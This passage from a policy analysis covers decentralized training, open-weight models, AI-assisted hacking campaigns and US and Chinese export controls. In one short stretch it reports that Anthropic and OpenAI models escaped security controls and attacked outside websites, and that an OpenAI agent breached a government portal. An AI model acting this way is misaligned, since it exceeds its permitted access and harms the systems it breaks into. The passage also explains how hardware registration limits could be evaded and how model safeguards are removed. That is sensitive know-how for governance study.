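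From these two comparisons, Epoch concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that the current growth rate, about twentyfold a year, could last three to six years. Both can be true only if the supply of available hardware also grows about fivefold a year. With a fixed supply, runs growing at the current rate would reach that limit in one to three years.

Open projects can train large models more simply by asking for donated computing power than by using decentralized networks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing power for an open model in September 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. Training will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times as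 much as Covenant-72B took and exceeds the cap in the MIRI draft. States could easily stop a run like this under a treaty because it depends on one donor.

### A weakness in the registration rules

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found in simulations that networks of hardware below registration limits like those in the MIRI draft could exceed proposed training thresholds. The draft already prohibited such networks, but inspectors might not notice them.

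MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) presents a remedy, which is to also require registration of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. A limit on computing speed alone does not account for memory, which determines how large a model a cluster can hold. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many separate clusters. More clusters mean more purchases and more people who know about them, so an illegal network would be easier to discover. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so a real network might behave differently.

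MIRI relies on three other measures. First, once governments had registered most of the world's AI chips, a buyer could not easily accumulate thousands of them unnoticed. Second, the agreement would reward and protect whistleblowers. An illegal frontier-scale network would need technicians to install and repair machines at tens of thousands of sites, and any of these technicians might report it. Third, the United States and China could demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors might use evidence from one site to find the rest. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret.

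That conclusion is plausible for the project MIRI has in mind. Only a government or a very rich company could pay for tens of thousands of sites, so such a project would mainly involve a state cheating or failing to police a large firm. The case for the register is weaker for consumer machines. A register of AI chips would probably leave out gaming cards, and two models of gaming card made up 55% of the outside machines in Pluralis-8B. The memory limit doesn't require the owner of one such card to register either.

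Volunteer networks are vulnerable in a different way because they have to recruit in public. Pluralis ran a website that showed where the participating machines were, and Bittensor records Covenant's participants on a public blockchain. A government inspector could join either network like anyone else. Both runs also depended on identifiable companies. Pluralis issued the digital credentials that machines needed to take part and could refuse to renew them, while Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American firm. Governments could have stopped both runs by giving orders to a few companies, provided those companies were in countries that had signed the treaty.

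*The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what governments could do if the memory limit is not enough. They could require smaller clusters to register, but inspectors would then have to look into many more people's affairs. They could ask internet providers to watch for the traffic that training produces, although a competent group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for decentralized training networks directly.

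### Whether compute thresholds can survive

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say that fears about decentralized training are overstated because only about a dozen companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Governments can track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large numbers of chips. If the providers shared this information, they could also notice a customer who split a large job among several of them.

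The Decentralization Research Center has good reason to be optimistic about decentralized AI, but it also found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training are concentrated. Its October 2026 survey, based on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives to the big AI companies, found working alternatives nearly everywhere else.

The opposing case is that a limit on computation fails once people can divide the computation up. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, points out that rules for data centres usually apply above a certain size, so a training run spread over enough places might not trigger the rules in any of them. The essay also argues that almost everyone in AI would benefit from better decentralized training. Large companies could use electricity from several regions, universities could pool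 their chips, and Chinese developers could make up for some of the effects of export controls. It predicts that strict control would drive AI development underground, as prohibition did to the drug trade. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called decentralized training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big companies take part.

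Which side is right depends largely on where a treaty sets its threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. Two of these set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and the MIRI draft at 10^24. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/2,000 of the highest cap. Even a network the size of folding@home would reach only 1/50 of it, so Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for a treaty with a cap of 10^27.

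The argument is much less convincing for a cap of 10^24. Covenant's participants had roughly 140 B200s running between them on average, and at that rate they would have reached the cap in about five and a half months. Far more than a dozen organisations own that many chips. Inspectors could still find a group like Covenant's, whose participants each had enough hardware to require registration, but they would have to watch hundreds or thousands of owners, and more as chips became cheaper. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can control by watching large data centres.

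Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument from ownership further. Transformer notes that this kind of training needs fewer exchanges between chips than ordinary training, so developers might no longer need the big sites and fibre connections that make them easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that people understood it less well. For INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized example, Prime Intellect downloaded QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and improved it. A network that begins with a strong published model can skip the expensive part of training, and the computation it adds may stay below any cap a treaty sets for new models.

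## What private groups can run, and what they have done

Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs a computer that can run the model and the skill to use its output. To make a biological weapon, they would also need materials and a laboratory. Hackers need much less. In 2026, several of them, including one who probably worked alone, used open-weight models in successful attacks. In biology, the best evidence is a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, which found no clear benefit to novices.

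### The hardware a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while it works, so the size of the model largely determines who can run it. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and users can round them to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion weights then takes up:

(30 billion × 4 bits) / (8 bits per byte) = 15 gigabytes

This fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and leaves room for the text the model is working on.

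In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a card like this with the best models of any size. According to a copy of its findings on Longterm Wiki, anyone with one such card, which cost under $2,500, could match the performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch used four general measures, including a test of graduate-level science questions. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

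Epoch's list of its work in late November 2026 includes no update to this figure. The figure may not hold for hacking, which takes hundreds of steps, many of which a model could get wrong. A small model could do well on exam questions and still fail to carry out an attack on a company's network. The leading open-weight models are also far too large for a gaming card, and nobody has shown that a model small enough to fit on one retains their hacking ability.

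People who can't run a large open-weight model at home can rent access from one of the many companies that host such models and charge by the token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A host can keep records of its customers and close their accounts, but criminals can use other people's accounts. In the autumn of 2026, Amazon's security researchers observed hackers using stolen access keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

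### Kimi K3 and the limit on memory

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test of how much control over an open-weight model a treaty could get by regulating hardware. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, a commentary from the day Moonshot released the weights, puts the model at 2.8 trillion weights and calls it the largest open-weight model so far. At 4 bits each, the weights take up:

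(2.8 trillion × 4 bits) / (8 bits per byte) = 1,400 gigabytes

A company that kept all of Kimi K3 in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, would be 120 gigabytes over the 1,280-gigabyte limit in MIRI's amended draft, even before it stored any users' conversations. It would need at least 18 H100s, and an owner can have only 16 without registering. The company could register and keep running the model, but inspectors would know where the machines were and could monitor them.

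The draft could thus apply to a company that hosts Kimi K3 at full speed, but not to a person who only has the file on a two-terabyte drive.

A determined owner could also run the model without registering. Rounding the weights to 3 bits would shrink them to 1,050 gigabytes, which is within the limit, though the model would probably make more mistakes. Or the owner could keep some or all of the weights in ordinary server memory, which the limit doesn't count.

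Ordinary memory is slower, and this matters because a computer has to read every weight it uses each time the model writes a token. Very large models usually use only a small part of their weights for any one token. Suppose that Kimi K3 uses 50 billion, a figure assumed here for the sake of the example. At 4 bits each, that is 25 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read more than 3,000 gigabytes a second from its own memory, while a server might read 300 from ordinary memory:

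(300 gigabytes per second) / (25 gigabytes per token) = 12 tokens per second

This is faster than most people read and comes to about a million tokens a day, which would be enough for someone who wanted advice or help with a single program.

A machine with little fast memory would be much too slow for a large automated attack. In one intrusion that the security company CrowdStrike investigated, AI agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). (An agent is a model that software lets act on its own, for example by running commands.) Models read faster than they write, but a machine that read 100 tokens a second would still need 162 days to read that many. The real time would be shorter, because agents resend much of the same text and a computer can reuse its earlier work. Even so, a limit on fast memory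 would hamper an attack on two hundred organisations at once more than an attack on one.

Smaller versions of the leading models weaken the limit more than slow memory does. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has also published the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 Flash. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, an eighth of the limit, and fit on three H100s with room to spare. A limit low enough to cover three H100s would also cover many university departments and small companies.

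### How much skill a model can replace

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser is the clearest measurement of what an open-weight model can do with little human help. According to a Russian news article, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the researchers told the model which version of Firefox to attack and let it see the changes that developers had since made to the public code. The model then worked alone for 12 to 48 hours. It broke into six versions, at about $1,000 each, all released between 17 September and 26 October.

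Each of these attacks also depended on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time. Firefox's developers fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to produce a similar attack on Chrome but could not.

A closed model could do similar work earlier in the year. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. That rate can't be compared with Epoch's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes in each version.

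*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3. On a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. This took eight hours, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic gave the models flaws that were already public, so these results don't contradict Epoch's failure with Chrome.

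Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if customers or regulators saw open-weight models as dangerous. But Epoch, which doesn't sell models, got results that point the same way. If Anthropic's result for the Flash model is right, a model that can build working attacks already runs on hardware far below the limits in the MIRI draft.

The tests leave out much of what a criminal has to do. Specialists prepared the model's environment and could tell whether its attack was genuine. A criminal also has to reach victims, avoid detection and turn access into money. An expert may also contribute more in twenty minutes than a novice would in many hours.

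In one early case, DeepSeek replaced very little of a hacker's own skill. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had let the model choose targets and attack them without further instructions. *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that none of the automated attacks succeeded, but three that the hacker carried out by hand did. Andy Piazza, the company's director of threat research, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most AI attacks so far "are not very successful".

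The automated attacks whose records Palo Alto Networks recovered took place in May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. By June, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help them. Forum talk is poor evidence of what hackers can do, but attacks in the autumn were more successful.

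### Attacks on governments and banks

Most of the known autumn attacks involved ARTEX, a free, publicly downloadable program from a Chinese security engineer. It has no model of its own, so it connects to one the user chooses, gives it a security tester's tools, and divides the work among several agents.

The largest campaign is also the most often cited. In October 2026, CrowdStrike described attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, in which the attackers relied mainly on DeepSeek's model. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, call the attackers only "hackers", but CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021, and a CrowdStrike executive called the group a nation-state actor. If that is right, the campaign is mainly evidence of what a state's hackers do with AI. A government that wanted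 such attacks could give its hackers a private model if no public one existed.

The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told reporters that about 140 had been breached, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike had also described an attack on an unnamed Greek government body, and there is some outside support for this. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese group had broken into the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*, a Greek news report.

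AI mostly made the group faster. A person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while CrowdStrike saw ARTEX enter more than 1,500. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that AI adds speed and scale to existing methods but doesn't necessarily create new ones. In the Greek case, the agents got in with the help of data leaked in 2022 and 2024, which the human operator supplied and a newcomer with the same model would not have had.

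Attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October are better evidence about private groups. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that he may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, though nobody has confirmed his identity. He had asked for help with a résumé as a security researcher, so he may well have had professional training.

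The attacker in a campaign against South Korean banks used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash for most of the work and GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some of it, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Two of the institutions reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

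| Attackers | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently alone | Mainly DeepSeek | Three organisations breached, none by the automated attacks |
| Suspected lone criminal in the South Korean bank attacks | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Mainly DeepSeek, with an unidentified commercial model | Nine organisations confirmed, about 140 claimed |
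| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | Not named | Access to more than 2,250 customer accounts through a backup service |

Google's security researchers have seen several other groups use ARTEX since late August, including extortion gangs, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The researchers have found no evidence of attacks that run without any human direction. In November, the FBI warned that ARTEX let people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. The bank attacker was probably trained, which suggests that skill still helps, but the FBI's warning is a reason not to rely on attackers needing it.

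ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate. Researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet by early November.

### Whether public weights made the difference

Attackers can use an open-weight model without downloading it. DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and most accounts of these attacks don't say whether the attackers used that service or ran the models on their own machines. The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their ability, their low price and their tendency to comply when a request looks like legitimate security testing, and a closed model could have all three of these advantages.

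Some attackers may have run models themselves. CrowdStrike thinks Vapor Panda may have done so to save money. In a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, attackers broke in manually and then handed over to a language model, which gained control of administrator accounts in three to four days. Help Net Security describes the model as running on the attackers' own server. If that is literally true, they would have needed weights they could download, but the article doesn't name the model.

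Public weights also help attackers who only rent access. If DeepSeek closed their accounts, they could use another company that hosts the same model, or buy hardware and run it themselves. Attackers banned by a closed developer may also continue, but they have to find another model or use someone else's account.

Closed models were involved in some of the year's most serious incidents. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June. No criminal group was responsible for these incidents, so they are weak evidence about misuse by private groups. They do show that a company can keep its weights private and still lose control of a model, though a treaty could at least hold a known company responsible.

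Many attackers combine open and closed systems, so it is hard to say how much harm publishing the weights caused. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used a DeepSeek model to plan attacks and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out the commands. The bank attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 say state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, but that it wasn't always possible to tell which model a group had used (OODA Loop, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*).

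The companies that report attacks also sell security products. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* shows that CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing software such as its own. The company counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, but part of that rise could be because it had learned what to look for. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out a contradiction in Palo Alto Networks' report on the Chinese-speaking hacker. The report describes successful attacks on 11 systems in addition to the three data thefts, but later gives the total number of confirmed targets as three.

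Other gaps in the record probably hide misuse of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can review its users' requests and report what it finds, but when someone runs a model on their own machines, nobody else sees the requests. Investigators learned so much about the Chinese-speaking hacker and the bank attacker because both had left their files exposed on the internet. More careful attackers who ran their models locally could easily be missing from the record, and nobody knows how many there are.

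### What a laboratory trial found about biology

Unlike hacking, which can be done entirely at a computer, making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% achieved the trial's main goal, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

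Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The trial is much stronger evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten failed with or without AI.

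Open-weight models had caught up with GPT-5 by April 2026, so the trial's result is probably a fair guide to the open-weight models of early 2026, but a poor one to those released later that year. Yao Shunyu, who builds such models as Tencent's chief AI scientist, predicted in November that models' biological abilities would "soon" reach the point where they could do harm, but he gave no date.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience. A trained biologist has the manual skills that beginners lack, and might benefit more from a model that helps with planning or finds mistakes. There are fewer such people, and they still need supplies. Governments can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, whichever model the customers use.

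## What governments have done about published weights

Governments can give orders to the few companies that publish powerful models, but not to everyone who has downloaded one. Neither the United States nor China has a general rule against publishing weights, although both have tried to control other ways of sending AI abroad. In October 2026, China proposed requiring developers of its most advanced models to get an export licence, but promised almost automatic approval for open releases.

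### American controls on closed models

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP to many countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, so a developer anywhere in the world could have reduced the number of controlled models by publishing the weights of a more capable one.

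In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about China and technology, dates the rescission to that month. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came only on 16 November 2026, in a regulation that describes the rule as never enforced. The rule shows what American officials were willing to control in early 2025, but not whether the controls would have worked.

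The Commerce Department's licensing order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, as Khawam recounts. This was an unusual use of export law, because users had received only the models' answers, never the weights. The order was revoked in less than four weeks, according to the 6 July issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

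A government could not do the same to a model that people have already downloaded. Beijing could order Moonshot to stop serving Kimi K3 to foreigners, but other companies could keep hosting it.

### The American dispute over Chinese open models

On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up voluntary testing of high-risk frontier models before release, according to The Wire China. Some officials also suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against restrictions. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that by August the testing programme apparently did not cover open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. He thinks this was partly because of the campaign,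 though the government has published little about the programme.

More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibiting open weights, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail unnoticed, and that premature restrictions might drive innovation to other countries.

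Many of the signatories would lose business if open models disappeared. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and several others charge to host them. But the signatories also include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, security companies that have documented hackers using DeepSeek's models in attacks, so at least some of those making the argument about defence know the danger. The argument is most convincing for small organisations. Large ones can sometimes get special access to a strong closed model, as some have with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but a town council or a local hospital usually can't.

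MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a mistake, but he objects to exempting them from safety review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a model from the tests a closed version would undergo just because its developer decides to publish the weights.

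The usual objection to such tests is that they are pointless because people can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Developers can meet this objection by testing the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning. This is true but a weaker answer, because the developer of a closed model can shut down the account or withdraw the model.

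A review has little force unless the government can keep models that fail it off the market. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies.

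Both are partly right. Without the big platforms, a careless or unskilled user would have more trouble finding a banned model, and a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive to run without a cloud provider. But The Wire China notes that Chinese companies made 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. National barriers therefore don't keep publishers and users apart. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

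### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The list prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a much larger number, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. The draft, Announcement 48, would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, which would need an export licence.

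A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that AI for generating malicious code could endanger China and humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The state news agency Xinhua quoted the statement in a report on revisions to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

For large models, the draft would restrict what it calls core technology. This includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it and running it faster. A model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

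| Condition | Chinese models that meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None as of 20 October; the largest took about 2 × 10^25 | Understates models that use only some of their weights at a time |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Developers can stay just below it |
| Among the global top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body |

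ChinaTalk's analysis supplies the models in this table, using data from Epoch AI. One of them shows why the ministries added a condition on size. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, but the end of its name indicates that it uses only 95 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here, the rule of six operations per weight gives:

6 × 95 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

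That is about a ninth of the threshold. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights for every token would have taken about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold.

No model from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi or Z.ai has 2 trillion weights yet. All four companies have models above or near 1 trillion, so ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the limit, unless they deliberately build smaller ones.

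The top-ten condition could cover the most models. A model might qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide. GLM-5.3 could qualify through its hacking score, and a DeepSeek model through its popularity. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the ranking applies at the time of export. A developer could therefore wait until ten better models had appeared and then export without needing a licence under this condition. Such a rule protects a country's lead over its competitors, but a treaty against misuse would need a fixed limit.

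Size is also a poor guide to hacking ability, as the attack on Chrome by the much smaller GLM-5.3 Flash illustrates. Separate items in the draft would prohibit the export of certain AI technologies that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and would require a licence for AI that finds security flaws. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would count as one of the prohibited technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Chinese law firm, suggests that it may matter whether a system is designed mainly for such sensitive settings.

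None of the AI items that Akin lists is about helping people make pathogens, but the same announcement would prohibit exports of techniques for making microbes more dangerous.

### Two exceptions for open models

The draft still leaves considerable room for open-weight releases. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt despite its size, and the limit would matter only for its successors. New open releases of restricted technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as approval more or less on filing.

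The exemption for public technology rewards developers who publish early. ChinaTalk points out that they could rush out models before the rule takes effect, much as they could before the MIRI draft took effect. Automatic approval could still give the government some control, because officials would learn of releases and could later make approval less automatic for models that worried them. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says it isn't clear how immediate clearance would work in practice (reported in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

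The Chinese draft is stricter about private transfers. A company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, though one that used its own cloud abroad could get automatic approval. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and other online services without a licence, so the draft would not affect a hacker abroad who rented access to DeepSeek's own service. This is almost the reverse of the American order to Anthropic, which treated online use as an export.

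According to ChinaTalk, the controls on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. This would explain why the draft restricts a private sale to a foreign competitor more than publication to the whole world.

### What is already in force

One requirement in the announcement took effect immediately: companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun by 16 October. This covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry specifies later. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example.

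It is less clear whether a company must register before posting weights on a public website. Companies filling in the form are asked for details of exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that introduced this kind of temporary registration, and believes the ministry is collecting data before deciding what to license.

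The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, defended the proposal and said the consultation had ended, but mentioned no final list. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, but it gives the consultation dates in the present tense, so it may have been written earlier. Registration stays compulsory until the final list takes effect.

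### What Chinese developers changed

Several Chinese companies released models more cautiously in the weeks after the announcement. Alibaba announced its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, so users could not download the full version. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson report.

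The timing makes it plausible that the draft contributed. A company that expects a ban on exporting certain hacking tools has an obvious reason to make its model worse at hacking. The draft gives the company much less reason to withhold weights, because open releases would receive automatic approval.

But other causes are possible, and some began before October. Alibaba had kept earlier flagship models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. A company can also earn more from a model that customers can use only through its own service. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft. In 2025, China's internet regulator had urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, according to The Wire China.

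CrowdStrike also published its report on attacks with DeepSeek's model in October, and competitors would have wanted to avoid similar findings about their own products. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Separating these influences would require internal documents from the companies, or a clear statement from one of them that it had changed a model because of the draft. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that Chinese developers adjusted their releases while their government was signalling concern.

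It is also uncertain how much safer the altered models are. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost but doesn't eliminate the risk. Attack and defence also require overlapping skills, which is another reason for doubt. Outside testers could measure the effect by fine-tuning Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks and comparing them with earlier versions.

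The Chinese government doesn't seem to want to end open-weight models. In July, President Xi urged other countries to take advantage of open-source AI and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 describes China's policy as a balance between selling AI abroad and keeping strategic control of it.

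### Open models in the US–China talks

The misuse of open models by private groups has little or no place in the talks between the US and China. The only sign of the topic is in the unconfirmed agenda for the May summit in Beijing. Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

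On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the new dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology, and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not name open-weight models. The talks on testing could easily cover them, but only if the American side wanted to discuss models that its own testing programme apparently leaves out.

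China may be more open to discussing the subject. When the Commerce Ministry presented Announcement 48, its spokesperson said that China wanted dialogue with other countries about both the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it.

The US and Chinese governments had promised another exchange by November, and it isn't clear whether it took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come and reported no public information on who would staff the warning line. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed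 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement came from the leaders' meeting, and there is no public record of a separate session of the dialogue.

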